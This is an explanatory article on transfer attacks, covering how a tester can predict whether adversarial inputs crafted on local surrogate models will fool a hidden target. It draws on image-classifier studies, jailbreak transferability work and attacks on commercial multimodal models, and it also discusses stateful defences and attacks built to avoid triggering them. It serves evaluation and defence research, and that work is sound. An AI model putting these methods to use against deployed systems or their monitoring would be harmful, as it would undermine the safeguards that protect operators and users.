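# Predicting black-box attack success from local surrogate models

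## What a local model is asked to predict

An adversarial input is one that someone has altered to make a machine-learning model handle it wrongly. The most studied case is a photograph with a faint pattern added to its pixels. A person still sees a tram, for example, but an image classifier, which assigns each picture to a class, picks the wrong one. The nearest equivalent for a language model is a jailbreak, a prompt worded to elicit a response that the model's safety training should have prevented. Testers make such inputs to find out how often a model fails under attack.

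A tester with white-box access can read the model's parameters and compute its gradients, which show how each small change to the input would change the output. A tester with black-box access can at most submit inputs and read the answers, so the usual approach is to develop the attack on a second model. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) follows standard usage in defining the surrogate as any model whose parameters the attacker can access, and the target as the intended victim, whose parameters stay hidden. The attacker adjusts an input to optimise a loss computed on the surrogate, called the local loss, until the surrogate fails, and then submits that input to the target. If the target fails too, the input has transferred.

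*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (Katzir and Elovici, 2021) reports that around 30 to 70% of adversarial examples transferred in earlier studies. At a rate of 50%, it would be very useful for a tester to know which examples will transfer, whereas a rate near 0 or 100% would leave little to predict.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. The difference matters for prediction because untargeted attacks are much easier. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers, warns that success rates in easy settings can be so high that they show little about how the same attacks compare in harder ones.

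### What it costs to ask the target

A tester who submits every candidate to the target instead of predicting which will succeed faces rate limits, fees, and the risk of raising suspicion, as Suya and colleagues note. In one of their comparisons, on a target that returned its confidence in every class, an attack without surrogates succeeded every time but needed 2,317 queries on average. Starting the same attack from examples developed on four surrogates reduced the average to 117, and it still succeeded every time. Targets that return only a label are harder to attack. For targeted attacks, the best label-only method reached about 20% success within 10,000 queries, while methods that saw all the scores came close to 100%.

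A defender can also see long runs of queries. A query-based attack submits many near-copies of one input, which a "stateful" defence is designed to detect. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) describes how such a defence compares each new query with a store of earlier ones and, if the resemblance passes a threshold, rejects the query or bans the account. One such system, Blacklight, at first cut the success of leading black-box attacks to as low as 0%, but *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) notes that some known attacks get past it, and that defences of this type can mistake innocent sequences, such as stills from a security camera, for an attack.

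Some queries are also riskier for the attacker than others. In malware or intrusion detection, a query that the system flags can lead to rate-limiting, block-listing or investigation by a human. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) discusses attacks redesigned to trigger fewer flags, and argues that the few hundred flags they still trigger are more than enough to alert a defender.

Honest testers face a similar problem. According to *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), the risk of losing an account may deter researchers altogether. HackerOne, which runs vulnerability-reporting programmes, has since offered a framework as a partial remedy. Organisations that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith AI testing, but it covers only systems they own or control, according to Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing*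 (2026).

### Five predictions

"Does the local result predict the target result?" is really five questions, and they differ in what the tester compares.

| Decision | What the tester compares | What a measure has to get right |
|---|---|---|
| When to stop optimising | Successive steps of one attack | The step at which success on the target peaks |
| Which surrogate to use | Candidate local models | The order of the models by success on the target |
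| Which single example will work | Finished adversarial inputs | Success or failure, one input at a time |
| Which settings are best | Versions of an attack | The order of the versions by success on the target |
| What the target's failure rate will be | One target, or several | The rate itself |

A measure can work well for one prediction task and be useless for another. With the target and perturbation size held fixed, *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) finds that a surrogate's smoothness and its similarity to other models both correlate highly with attack success on the target. These correlations can help in choosing a surrogate, but smoothness cannot help in choosing among examples made on the same surrogate, because it has the same value for all of them.

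A surrogate's own resistance to attack may not reliably predict how well attacks built on it transfer to other models. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended image classifiers by their resistance to a strong white-box attack, drew one at random from each tenth of the ranking, and compared resistance with transfer. The correlations ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 depending on the attack, and the paper concludes that robustness is not a significant factor. With only ten models, though, a correlation must exceed roughly 0.63 in size to be significant at the usual 5% level. The experiment rules out resistance as a dependable rule for choosing surrogates, but it could have missed a moderate effect.

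The third row is the most demanding. Katzir and Elovici imagine someone trying to get past an airport's face-recognition system after practising on a different one. An 80% chance of transfer would be an excellent result in a research paper, but this person would not make the attempt with a 20% chance of being arrested. A defender who wants to know how exposed a system is needs only an average over many attempts.

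For the last row, the level itself matters, and levels measured on a local model can be badly off. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) report figures from their company, Scale AI, on 1,849 prompts that ask for help with cyber misuse. The leading open-weight model gave a violating answer to 44% of them. The rate was below 16% for every closed frontier model, and below 1% for the best two. The prompts were fixed rather than carried from one model to another as attacks, so the figures do not measure transfer, but they show how wrong a tester could be in using a downloadable model's failure rate to estimate a closed model's.

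Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, predict language models' jailbreak success rates from a handful of answers, whereas their full evaluation uses 2,622 prompts per model. They score the forecasts by mean absolute error, the average gap between the forecast and measured rates. They separately score how well the method identifies the most susceptible quarter of models, which is a ranking task.

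### Which attempts count

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that succeed. Local ASR is the rate on the surrogate, and target ASR is the rate on the target. Papers use different denominators to calculate these rates.

Some papers measure transfer success over every example the attack produced. *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains* (2023) defines its transferability score as the percentage of all examples crafted on the surrogate that the target misclassifies. Other papers count only the examples that fooled the surrogate. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) defines the "fooling rate" as Q/P, where P is the number of examples that fool the surrogate and Q is the number of those that also fool the target. The survey's glossary, however, uses the first definition,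 describing the fooling rate as the percentage of images that the target misclassifies. The two measures are equal when every example fools the surrogate, and they differ more as more examples fail to fool it.

Including inputs that the target misclassifies without any attack also inflates the measured success rate, because those errors are counted as successful attacks. Maho, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Furon (2023), in *How to choose your best allies for a transferable attack?*, used 100 images that all 48 of their models classified correctly. Checking this on a hidden target takes one query per image.

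Maho and colleagues' more basic complaint is that ASR ignores how much the attack changed the input. Only large changes fool a robust surrogate, and large changes will fool almost any weaker target. The target ASR is then very high even if the surrogate did little to point the attack in a useful direction. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) finds that, under a permissive test protocol, the choice of surrogate alone can still produce a high transfer rate and overstate transferability.

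### A thousand invented examples

Suppose a tester makes 1,000 adversarial examples on a surrogate and then, for once, gets to try all of them on the target.

| | Succeeds on target | Fails on target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds on surrogate | 360 | 540 | 900 |
| Fails on surrogate | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 370 | 630 | 1,000 |

Local ASR is 90%. Target ASR is 37% over all examples (370/1,000) and 40% among the examples that fooled the local model (360/900). Counting only the examples that fooled both models, but dividing by all 1,000, would give 36%.

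How well does local success predict target success here? The Pearson correlation measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line, from −1 (one falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Spearman correlation does the same with ranks in place of values, so it asks only whether the two quantities rise together, in a straight line or not. With yes-or-no outcomes the two coincide:

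(360 × 90 − 540 × 10) / √(900 × 100 × 370 × 630) ≈ 0.19

That is weak, and so is the AUROC, which is the chance that a score ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. There are 370 × 630 = 233,100 pairs of a target success and a target failure. In 32,400 of them, the success had also worked locally and the failure had not, which is the right order. In 195,300 pairs, the two had the same local result. The AUROC is therefore (32,400 + 97,650) / 233,100, or about 0.56.

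Of the 370 examples that succeeded on the target, 360 (97%) had also succeeded locally. Local success is therefore almost necessary for target success in this example, but it is a poor predictor of which examples will transfer, because 540 of the 630 target failures had also succeeded locally. A tester who discards the local failures saves 100 queries and loses 10 successes, which is a reasonable trade. The local result can't help rank the remaining 900 examples because it is the same for all of them. If all 1,000 had succeeded locally, as is often nearly the case in real attacks, the AUROC would be exactly 0.5 and the correlation would be undefined, because the local result would not vary.

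Calibration is separate from ranking. A forecaster is calibrated if the predicted chances match how often successes occur, so that about 40% of the cases given a 40% chance succeed. A forecaster who gave every local success here a 40% chance and every local failure a 10% chance would be perfectly calibrated on these 1,000 examples but would still have an AUROC of only 0.56. A score can also rank every example correctly while its values are far too high, which makes it useful for choosing what to submit but misleading as a forecast. As a forecast of the target ASR, the 90% local ASR would be 53 percentage points too high.

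Published correlations and AUROCs don't show whether a predicted attack success rate (ASR) is too high or too low. Helm and colleagues scored jailbreaks with two judges, which decide whether a language model's response counts as a successful attack. One judge looks for refusal phrases, and the other is itself a language model. Across 79 models, the two sets of ASRs had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 and a Spearman correlation of 0.87. The judges therefore largely agree on which models are weaker, but correlations that high are possible even if one judge counts twice as many successes as the other. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, 2025) uses AUROC to measure how well a jailbreak's strength on one language model predicts its success on another. This is useful for predicting which prompts will transfer, but it doesn't give the share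 that will.

### How much of the target a measure needs

A tester can compute a local-only measure without any contact with the target. One example is Maho and colleagues' TransQ, which takes an adversarial example made on one surrogate and measures how large a change in that direction the tester's other models need before they fail. The tester uses these held-out local models to estimate transfer and keeps them out of the attack's optimisation.

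A few-query measure needs a small number of the target's answers. ModSim, from the same paper, sends the target 200 ordinary photographs and compares its labels with the surrogate's. None of these queries contains an attack, so they should be less likely to set off the defences described above than a run of near-identical images.

A diagnostic measure needs the target's gradients or internal activations, or an attack run directly on the target with full access. Gu and colleagues describe one that divides the damage an example made on the surrogate does to the target by the damage an example made on the target would do. This ratio helps explain why attacks transfer, but nobody can compute it for a hidden model. The similarity measure that Angell and colleagues use is also diagnostic, because it uses the internal activations of both language models. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* (2022), a study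 of commercial cloud vision services, could check earlier findings about gradients only on local stand-ins because the services do not reveal their gradients.

Whether a measure is diagnostic or local-only can depend on which models it compares. Gradient agreement is diagnostic when it compares a surrogate with the hidden target. It is local-only when it compares the surrogate with a held-out local model, and it is then evidence about the target only to the extent that the held-out model resembles the target. *The Efficacy of Transformer-based Adversarial Attacks in Security Domains* splits transfer into "transmissibility", how well examples made on a model fool other models, and "receivability", how easily examples made on other models fool that model. A tester with enough local models can measure a surrogate's transmissibility directly, but has to infer a hidden target's receivability from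 the target's own answers or by assuming that it behaves like the local models.

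## Local success and local loss as signals to stop

Most transfer attacks on images build the adversarial input in small steps, called iterations. In each iteration, the attacker uses the gradient of the local loss to change the pixels slightly in the direction that improves the loss, while keeping the total change within a fixed limit. Every iteration produces an image that the attacker could send to the target, so the attacker has to choose one. Without the target's answers, the two obvious guides are local ASR and whether the local loss is still improving.

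*Going Further* (2023) uses "early stopping" to mean ending the surrogate's training early, which often makes the surrogate better for developing attacks. This section instead covers when to stop the attack.

### Local and target results over a long run

In 2023, Suya and colleagues tested both signals by recording them alongside target ASR. Their surrogate was an ensemble of four image classifiers (DenseNet-121, Inception-v4, ResNet-50 and VGG-16). The targets were four models from the same families (DenseNet-201, Inception-v3, ResNet-101 and VGG-19) and two models trained on adversarial images to resist them. The test images were 100 photographs from ImageNet, a standard set of labelled images, and every target classified all of them correctly before the attack.

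All 11 attacks extended the same basic iterative method. Some add momentum, which carries gradients over from earlier iterations, and others compute gradients on altered copies of the image. Researchers usually run untargeted attacks of this kind for 10 iterations and targeted ones for 40. Suya and colleagues ran targeted attacks for 100 iterations, then reran all the attacks for 30 minutes per batch of five images. They measured target ASR at every iteration, which an attacker with a hidden target could not do.

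Longer runs usually made attacks more successful. The success rate of one targeted attack, MIDI-FGSM, rose from under 20% to nearly 80% on DenseNet-201, and that of another, SMIMI-FGSM, rose from about 75% to about 85%. A defender who tested MIDI-FGSM only at the usual run length would have badly underestimated their exposure to it.

After its initial rise, however, MIDI-FGSM's success rate fluctuated between 70% and 80%. With 100 images, a fall of ten points means that at least ten images that had fooled the target no longer did. The best iteration therefore differs from image to image, and even the best single stopping point for the whole set would miss some successes.

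Local ASR reached 100% almost immediately, even when target ASR was low, so an attacker who stopped at that point would have stopped too soon. Suya and colleagues also plotted the local loss for SMIMI-FGSM in two cases from settings they class as harder.

| | Targeted attack on DenseNet-201 | Untargeted attack on an adversarially trained Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Target ASR | Began to level off after 500–750 seconds | Peaked at about ten iterations |
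| Local loss | Kept falling slightly after that | Kept growing until the end of the run |
| Effect of waiting for the loss to settle | Wasted computing time | A worse attack than the one at the peak |

The loss moves in opposite directions in the two columns because the targeted attack minimises its loss, while this untargeted attack maximises the surrogate's error. In both cases, the loss was still improving from the attack's point of view. In the first case, continuing only wastes time, though more than half of the 30-minute run came after target ASR had begun to level off. In the second, the attack produces its best image early, and the attacker continues to the end with no sign that later images are worse.

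These two plots of one attack are enough to rule out either signal as a general stopping rule, but they can't show how often the signals fail, or by how much on a typical target.

### Why local success stops being informative

Local ASR fails as a signal to stop because it soon becomes constant. The attacker uses the surrogate's gradients to make the surrogate fail, so after a few iterations the attack succeeds locally on every image. From then on, local ASR is 100% whether target ASR is 20%, 80% or falling. It therefore cannot rank the iterations, just as identical local results could not rank the images in the earlier invented example.

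Success also depends on crossing a threshold, and the target's threshold may be further away than the surrogate's. For example, an image moving in a straight line towards the wrong class might be misclassified by the surrogate after one unit and by the target only after three. Local ASR is already 100% after one unit. The attack on the target needs the next two units, but they appear locally only as the surrogate's growing confidence in the wrong class.

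The surrogate's confidence may be a better signal than success because it can keep growing after the surrogate has been fooled, but it may also level off. A classifier gives each class a raw score, called a logit, before it converts the scores into probabilities. Confidence can be tracked as the margin between the logit of the class the attacker wants and the logits of the others. *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) tracked the logits of 50 adversarial images made on a ResNet-50 with cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers. The logits of the wanted and unwanted classes both rose quickly in the first few iterations, and the margin between them soon stopped growing.

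Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, explain why cross-entropy can level off early in a targeted attack. If z is the surrogate's score for the wanted class and p is the probability it gives that class, then:

- The cross-entropy loss is −log p, and its gradient with respect to z is −(1 − p).
- The "logit loss" is simply −z, and its gradient with respect to z is always −1.

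The cross-entropy gradient shrinks from size 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.01 at p = 0.99, where the loss is already close to its minimum of zero. The logit loss has no lower bound, and *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) notes that its value can keep growing in size indefinitely. Stopping when the loss levels off is therefore a different rule for each loss, even on the same surrogate and image.

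The choice matters a great deal on the target. Zhao, Liu and Larson made targeted attacks on a ResNet-50 from 1,000 images and tried them on a DenseNet-121:

| Loss | Target ASR after 20 iterations | After 100 | After 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 26.9% | 39.4% | 42.6% |
| Logit | 29.3% | 63.3% | 72.5% |

After 20 iterations, the most that earlier work typically allowed, cross-entropy and the logit loss look almost equally good, but after 300 they are 30 points apart. Zhao, Liu and Larson attribute the gap to the shrinking gradient, but that may not be the whole explanation. Their attacks use only the sign of the gradient at each pixel, so each step is the same size however small the gradient becomes. Cross-entropy can also improve because the other classes' scores fall, whereas the logit loss improves only if the target class's score rises.

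### How an attack can improve locally and get worse on the target

The local loss often keeps improving after the attack has stopped getting better against the target, which is its main weakness as a signal to stop.

The usual explanation is that the attack overfits the surrogate, much as a model can overfit its training data. Some patterns that fool the surrogate would also fool many other classifiers, while others work only because of peculiarities in how that surrogate learned its task. The local loss doesn't distinguish between them. Early in a run, changes that help against the surrogate tend to help against the target as well. Once the attack has used up most of those, further local progress has to come from the surrogate's peculiarities. Because the total change to the image is limited, the new changes can also undo useful old ones. For example, if a step gains five units of local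 progress from a quirk of the surrogate and loses two from a pattern that also fools the target, the local loss improves by three units but the target becomes harder to fool.

Suya and colleagues observed the divergence but did not measure which patterns the attack used. They suggest only that the local objective may not align well enough with the target. Zhao, Liu and Larson offer some indirect support for overfitting. In their targeted attacks, randomly resizing and padding the image in each iteration greatly improved transfer, while momentum or a fixed form of smoothing made little difference on its own. They argue that the random changes stop the attack from relying on details that matter only to the surrogate. Their results are consistent with overfitting, but other explanations might also fit, including the smoothness of the surrogate's loss.

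This problem is likely to appear on the adversarially trained Inception-v3, since none of the four surrogates had adversarial training. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* (2021) found a similar split, with large-step attacks doing better on undefended models and small-step attacks doing better on defended ones. Both kinds of attack used the same surrogate, so results on the surrogate alone could not have shown which step size would work better on a given target.

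A stopping rule that uses only the surrogate must choose the same iteration for every target, because the local curves don't depend on the target. If two targets are most vulnerable at different iterations, the rule will miss the best iteration for at least one of them. It could still be useful if the best iterations are close together or if missing them reduces attack success only slightly, but whether either is true has to be measured.

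### Equal iterations and equal time

Papers often compare attacks after the same number of iterations. Suya and colleagues argue that this is unfair because some attacks take far longer per iteration than others, and an attacker cares about what an attack can achieve in the time available.

The example compares MIDI-FGSM with SMI-FGSM, an attack that steadies its gradients using neighbouring parts of the image. At equal iterations, SMI-FGSM is slightly ahead on DenseNet-201, even at 100 iterations. But MIDI-FGSM completes nearly twice as many iterations in the same amount of time, which puts it ahead when both attacks run for equally long.

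In a hypothetical example, attack A takes two seconds per iteration and attack B takes one. After 40 iterations each, A succeeds 60% of the time and B 55%. After 80 seconds each, A has run 40 iterations and is at 60%, while B has run 80 and is at 70%. Both comparisons are correct, but only the second is useful to someone who has 80 seconds to run an attack.

The number of iterations can reverse a ranking even if the attacks run at the same speed, so a tester who tunes the loss on short runs may choose one that does worse on long runs. Zhao, Liu and Larson compared cross-entropy with Po+Trip, a loss that earlier researchers had designed to stop the gradient from shrinking. They used an ensemble of surrogates and averaged success rates over six targets. Po+Trip did better after 20 iterations, with 56.8% against 51.6%, but cross-entropy did better after 100, with 87.7% against 84.4%.

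This matters for tuning because run length affects every other choice. A setting that speeds up early progress looks good in a short test, and one that makes each iteration slower but more effective looks good when time is ignored. Running both attacks for longer fixes the first problem but not the second.

Attacks that query the target have the same difficulty. Suya and colleagues compared two untargeted attacks on an Inception-v3 model that returned only labels. BayesOpt, which uses a lot of local computation to plan each query, had the higher success rate when queries were few. RayS, which needs much less local computation, did significantly better when both attacks ran for the same time.

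Running time is also an imperfect measure, because it depends on the hardware and on how well the code is written. Suya and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to standardise, and they ran one experiment at a time on a single machine to keep their timings accurate. A laboratory with a different graphics card could still find a different ratio between the running times of two attacks, so a comparison is more useful if it reports success at every iteration and how long each iteration took.

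The choice of targets also matters, because testing on targets similar to the surrogates can hide differences that would matter on an unfamiliar target. Each ordinary target in Suya and colleagues' study had a related architecture among the surrogates. Zhao, Liu and Larson found that in such a setting, all three of their losses approached the same high success rate after 100 iterations. When no surrogate shared the target's architecture, the logit loss did much better than the other two.

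### Longer runs do not always help

Suya and colleagues recommend running attacks until success rates level off. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, instead recommend stopping momentum attacks early. They ran three of these attacks for up to 100 iterations on an Inception-v3 and tested the results on a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and a VGG-19. All three attacks converged within ten iterations, and running them for longer did not improve transfer and sometimes harmed it.

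Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the type of attack. The three momentum attacks were untargeted, and so was the attack that peaked at about ten iterations in Suya and colleagues' experiment. Suya and colleagues saw their largest gains from longer runs in targeted attacks. Zhao, Liu and Larson also found that untargeted attacks converge quickly while targeted ones need many more iterations.

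Whether an attack is targeted does not by itself determine how many iterations it should run. *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Examples with New Iteration Framework* extended an untargeted attack from 10 to 50 iterations and gained an average of 6.9% on three undefended targets. That attack combined momentum with altered copies of the image, which may have delayed overfitting. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) tested seven attacks and found that adding iterations helped all but the most basic one at first.

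Following the advice to wait for a plateau also requires a success rate to watch. Researchers who compare attacks on targets they control can watch target ASR, but a tester with a hidden target has only the local measures. Suya and colleagues explicitly say that testers should use neither local success nor local loss to decide when to stop. They briefly consider continuing for as long as the local measures improve, but their own adversarially trained target is a counterexample. They leave developing better predictors to future work.

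### The search for a validated stopping rule

A year before that recommendation, *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) encountered the same problem while comparing attacks. Its momentum attack transferred best partway through the run, so comparing final iterations would have been unfair. The paper instead chose the iteration for each image by leave-one-out validation, using the results on all the other images.

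This is a sound way to compare attacks because it avoids the optimistic bias of choosing the best iteration for an image and then scoring the attack on that same image. But choosing the iteration requires many predictions from the target. A full record for 100 images and 100 iterations would take 10,000 queries. A tester with a hidden target also faces a different problem, since they need a stopping point that carries over to a new model and this method tests whether it carries over to a new image.

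There is little evidence from current systems. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) tested one targeted attack on six commercial multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. It used 100 image pairs per model at each run length.

| Iterations | Mean target ASR | Points below the best length |
|---|---|---|
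| 100 | 69.5% | 16.0 |
| 300 | 85.5% | 0 |
| 400 | 82.5% | 3.0 |
| 500 | 84.5% | 1.0 |

Stopping too early reduced attack success much more than stopping too late did. The best number of iterations is less certain. Across the six models, the one-point gap between 300 and 500 iterations amounts to 6 attempts out of 600. The results also varied by model. Running 500 iterations did better than 300 on two models, including GPT-5.4, made no difference on one, and did worse on three. The paper chose 300 as its default using these same six models. That may be sensible, but it hasn't been tested on a seventh model.

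No stopping rule appears to have been validated on targets that played no part in choosing it. To test one properly, researchers would fix the rule in advance, including which local measure it uses, and then apply it to several kinds of new targets, including some adversarially trained models. For each target, they would subtract the success rate at the iteration the rule chose from the highest rate the attack reached at any iteration. They would need to find the peak iteration on one set of images and measure its success rate on another, because the highest point of a noisy curve is partly luck.

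The rule would also have to do better than stopping after a fixed number of iterations, which requires no extra computation. On the six commercial models, any tested length from 300 to 500 iterations would have come within three points of the best average. A signal taken from held-out local models would be worth using only if it also did better than a fixed number on new targets, however closely it had followed target ASR on the models used to develop it.

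## Gradient agreement and smoothness of the loss

Local ASR and local loss measure an attack's progress on the surrogate, but not whether its current direction would also work on the target. That depends on the shape of both models' losses around the image. Some measures of this shape correlate strongly with target ASR, but the strongest requires the target's gradients.

### What a small step on the surrogate does to the target

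A model's input gradient is an arrow in the space of possible images. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and its length is the rate of the rise. Suppose an attacker changes an image by a distance e along the surrogate's gradient. If e is small enough for the target's loss to behave like a straight slope, then:

rise in target's loss ≈ e × (length of target's gradient) × (cosine of the angle between the two gradients)

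The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. With e = 1, a target gradient of length 2 and a cosine of 0.25, the loss rises by 0.5. An attacker who knew the target's gradient would follow it, so the cosine would be 1 and the loss would rise by 2.

The length of the surrogate's gradient does not appear in the formula. Doubling the surrogate's loss everywhere would double its gradient but would not change the attack's effect on the target.

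Cosines between the gradients of real models are small. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, the 2023 paper on surrogate smoothness mentioned earlier, trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The average cosine between an ordinary ResNet18 and an ordinary VGG16 was 0.141, an angle of about 82°. This is much higher than chance, since these images have 3,072 values and two random directions in that many dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.018 in absolute value. By the formula, the attacker gets only 14% of the rise in loss available to someone who knows the target. The attack nevertheless fooled the VGG16 71.4% of the time at the middle of three limits on the change to each pixel, so a small share of the possible rise can be enough if the target is fragile.

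The formula also assumes that the attacker limits the total length of the change. Most image attacks instead limit the change to each pixel and use only the sign of each pixel's gradient. For example, if the target's gradient for a two-pixel image is (4, −1) and the surrogate's is (1, 3), the cosine is only 0.08. But a sign step raises both pixels equally and increases the target's loss by 3 units out of a possible 5. The cosine is therefore a rough guide for such attacks, even over a very small step.

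### Gradient size, alignment and variability

Demontis, Melis and colleagues derived this account in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018; published at USENIX Security 2019) and proposed three quantities to measure.

| Quantity | What it measures | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Input-gradient size | The length of the target's gradient | The target |
| Gradient alignment | The cosine between the two gradients | The pair |
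| Loss variability | How much the surrogate's loss on an image changes when the tester retrains it on a fresh sample of data | The surrogate and its training |

The first two come straight from the formula. Loss variability reflects the risk that the attack finds a peak in the loss that exists only because of the particular images in the surrogate's training set. Suppose three retrained copies of one surrogate have losses of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 on an image, while three copies of another have losses of 0.2, 0.4 and 2.4. Both average 1.0, but the variances are 0.03 and 0.99. A peak found on one copy of the second surrogate may not exist on another copy, let alone on the target.

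Demontis and colleagues tested the account on images of handwritten 8s and 9s. They trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on 5,900 different ones, attacked 1,000 test images, and repeated the experiment ten times. They used six learning algorithms, including support vector machines, random forests and small neural networks, each in a more complex and a less complex version. They also tested Android malware detectors.

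Models with larger input gradients were more vulnerable. For every algorithm that could be attacked directly, the less complex version had smaller gradients and resisted attack better. Surrogates whose gradients aligned better with the target's produced more successful transfer attacks. Surrogates with lower loss variability typically did too, and these tended to be the less complex models.

Demontis and colleagues warn that gradient size and loss variability are comparable only between models trained with the same algorithm. For example, a support vector machine with larger gradients than a neural network is not necessarily easier to fool. Gradient alignment does not have this restriction, so it can rank surrogates of different kinds against one target. The size of the target's gradients is the same whichever surrogate the tester uses, so it cannot rank surrogates, but it is relevant to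 how often the target will fail.

A tester also cannot judge a surrogate's variability by counting its parameters. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* defines complexity by the number of layers and parameters, and finds that transfer neither rises nor falls steadily as complexity increases. This doesn't contradict the earlier result, because the two papers measured different things.

### Smoothness and alignment in deep networks

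The neural networks in the digit experiment had two hidden layers of 50 neurons each. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* extended the account to deep image classifiers and replaced loss variability with smoothness, which can be measured without retraining.

Smoothness describes how slowly the gradient changes as the image changes. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, measures this change, and its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. The paper averages this eigenvalue over many unaltered images, and a smaller average means a smoother model. On a smooth surrogate, the direction that raises the loss at the original image remains useful farther from that image. The paper also argues that a smooth loss has fewer and wider peaks, and so should vary less between retrainings. The paper's second measure, gradient similarity, averages the cosine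 that Demontis and colleagues call alignment.

The paper trained surrogates with many methods and correlated each property with target ASR. It did this separately for four targets and three limits on the change to each pixel, on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNette (a ten-class subset of ImageNet), which gives 24 correlations for each property.

| Property | Lowest correlation with target ASR | Highest |
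|---|---|---|
| Gradient alignment | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| Surrogate's smoothness | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Surrogate's accuracy | −0.26 | 0.29 |
| Chance that the attack fools the surrogate | −0.16 | 0.20 |

The correlations in the last two rows may be near zero because the paper deliberately used accurate surrogates and a strong attack, so neither property could vary much. An inaccurate surrogate could still be a bad choice. Local success has the same weakness here as it did when used as a stopping signal.

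Combining smoothness and alignment in one regression accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in target ASR between surrogates. Adding accuracy and local success raised that share by at most five percentage points. The balance between the two main measures depends on how much the attacker may change the image. Squaring the published correlations gives the share that each accounts for alone. For a ResNet50 target on CIFAR-10, the shares are:

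| Limit on the change | Smoothness alone | Alignment alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 29% | 83% | 91% |
| Middle | 44% | 70% | 89% |
| Largest | 57% | 58% | 88% |

The first-order account predicts this pattern. Over a tiny step, only the gradient's starting direction matters, but over a longer one the surrogate's gradient also has to stay useful along the way. On ImageNette the pattern is weaker, and alignment remains a much better predictor than smoothness at every perturbation limit.

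These regressions describe the data used to fit them. Each target and limit has its own equation, so explaining a high share of the variation for one target does not show that the equation would predict results on another. The equations also include alignment with the target, which a tester cannot measure when the target is hidden. Smoothness alone accounts for between 17% and 60% of the variation.

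### Why the smoothest surrogate may not be the best

Many training methods that make a surrogate smoother also make its gradients less aligned with those of an ordinary target. The paper's main example is adversarial training. As the alterations to the training images grow, smoothness improves quickly and then levels off, while alignment with ordinary targets keeps falling. Target ASR first rises and then declines, so the best surrogate is one that has had a little adversarial training.

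The same rise and fall appeared on a commercial image-recognition service from Alibaba Cloud. At the lower of two limits on how much the image could change, untargeted attacks succeeded 18.6% of the time with an ordinary surrogate, 35.0% with a lightly adversarially trained one and 15.6% with a heavily adversarially trained one. At the higher limit, the rates were 52.2%, 82.6% and 60.0%, so the heavily trained surrogate did better than the ordinary one. *Transfer Attacks Revisited* had found no strong correlation between adversarial training and transfer to such services. A relationship that rises and then falls can produce a weak correlation, which may explain part of the disagreement.

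This may also help explain why surrogate robustness failed to predict transfer in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*. All of its surrogates were defended models. If most had already gained nearly all the smoothness they could, the remaining differences in robustness would have had little effect on transfer. The experiment didn't measure smoothness, so this is only a possible explanation.

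Label smoothing shows more clearly how relying on smoothness can mislead a tester. This training method replaces labels such as "100% cat" with slightly less certain ones. It made the CIFAR-10 surrogates smoother but reduced their average alignment with an ordinary VGG16 from 0.141 to 0.047. At the middle limit, target ASR on that model fell from 71.4% to between 44.8% and 46.8%, depending on the strength of the smoothing.

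Even among training methods that don't deliberately alter the data, the smoother surrogate doesn't always transfer better. Input-gradient regularisation penalises large input gradients during training, while sharpness-aware minimisation looks for model parameters that can change slightly without raising the training loss much. Input-gradient regularisation gave smoother surrogates, but those trained with sharpness-aware minimisation transferred better in 23 of 24 comparisons on CIFAR-10 and worse in 21 of 24 on ImageNette.

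### Where alignment fails to rank models

Alignment doesn't always predict success either. The paper also reports attacks on a VGG16 trained with mixup, a method that blends pairs of images and their labels. For this model, the alignment and success figures don't match at all.

| Surrogate | Alignment with the mixup-trained target | Untargeted target ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.038 | 69.3% |
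| Mixup | 0.160 | 54.4% |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation with input regularisation | 0.073 | 94.5% |

The surrogate trained the same way as the target had by far the best alignment but the lowest success rate. Smoothness is one plausible reason, since mixup mostly made the CIFAR-10 surrogates less smooth, while the combined method was designed to improve both smoothness and alignment. Another possible reason is that alignment on the original photographs does not reflect alignment later in the attack, after the image has changed.

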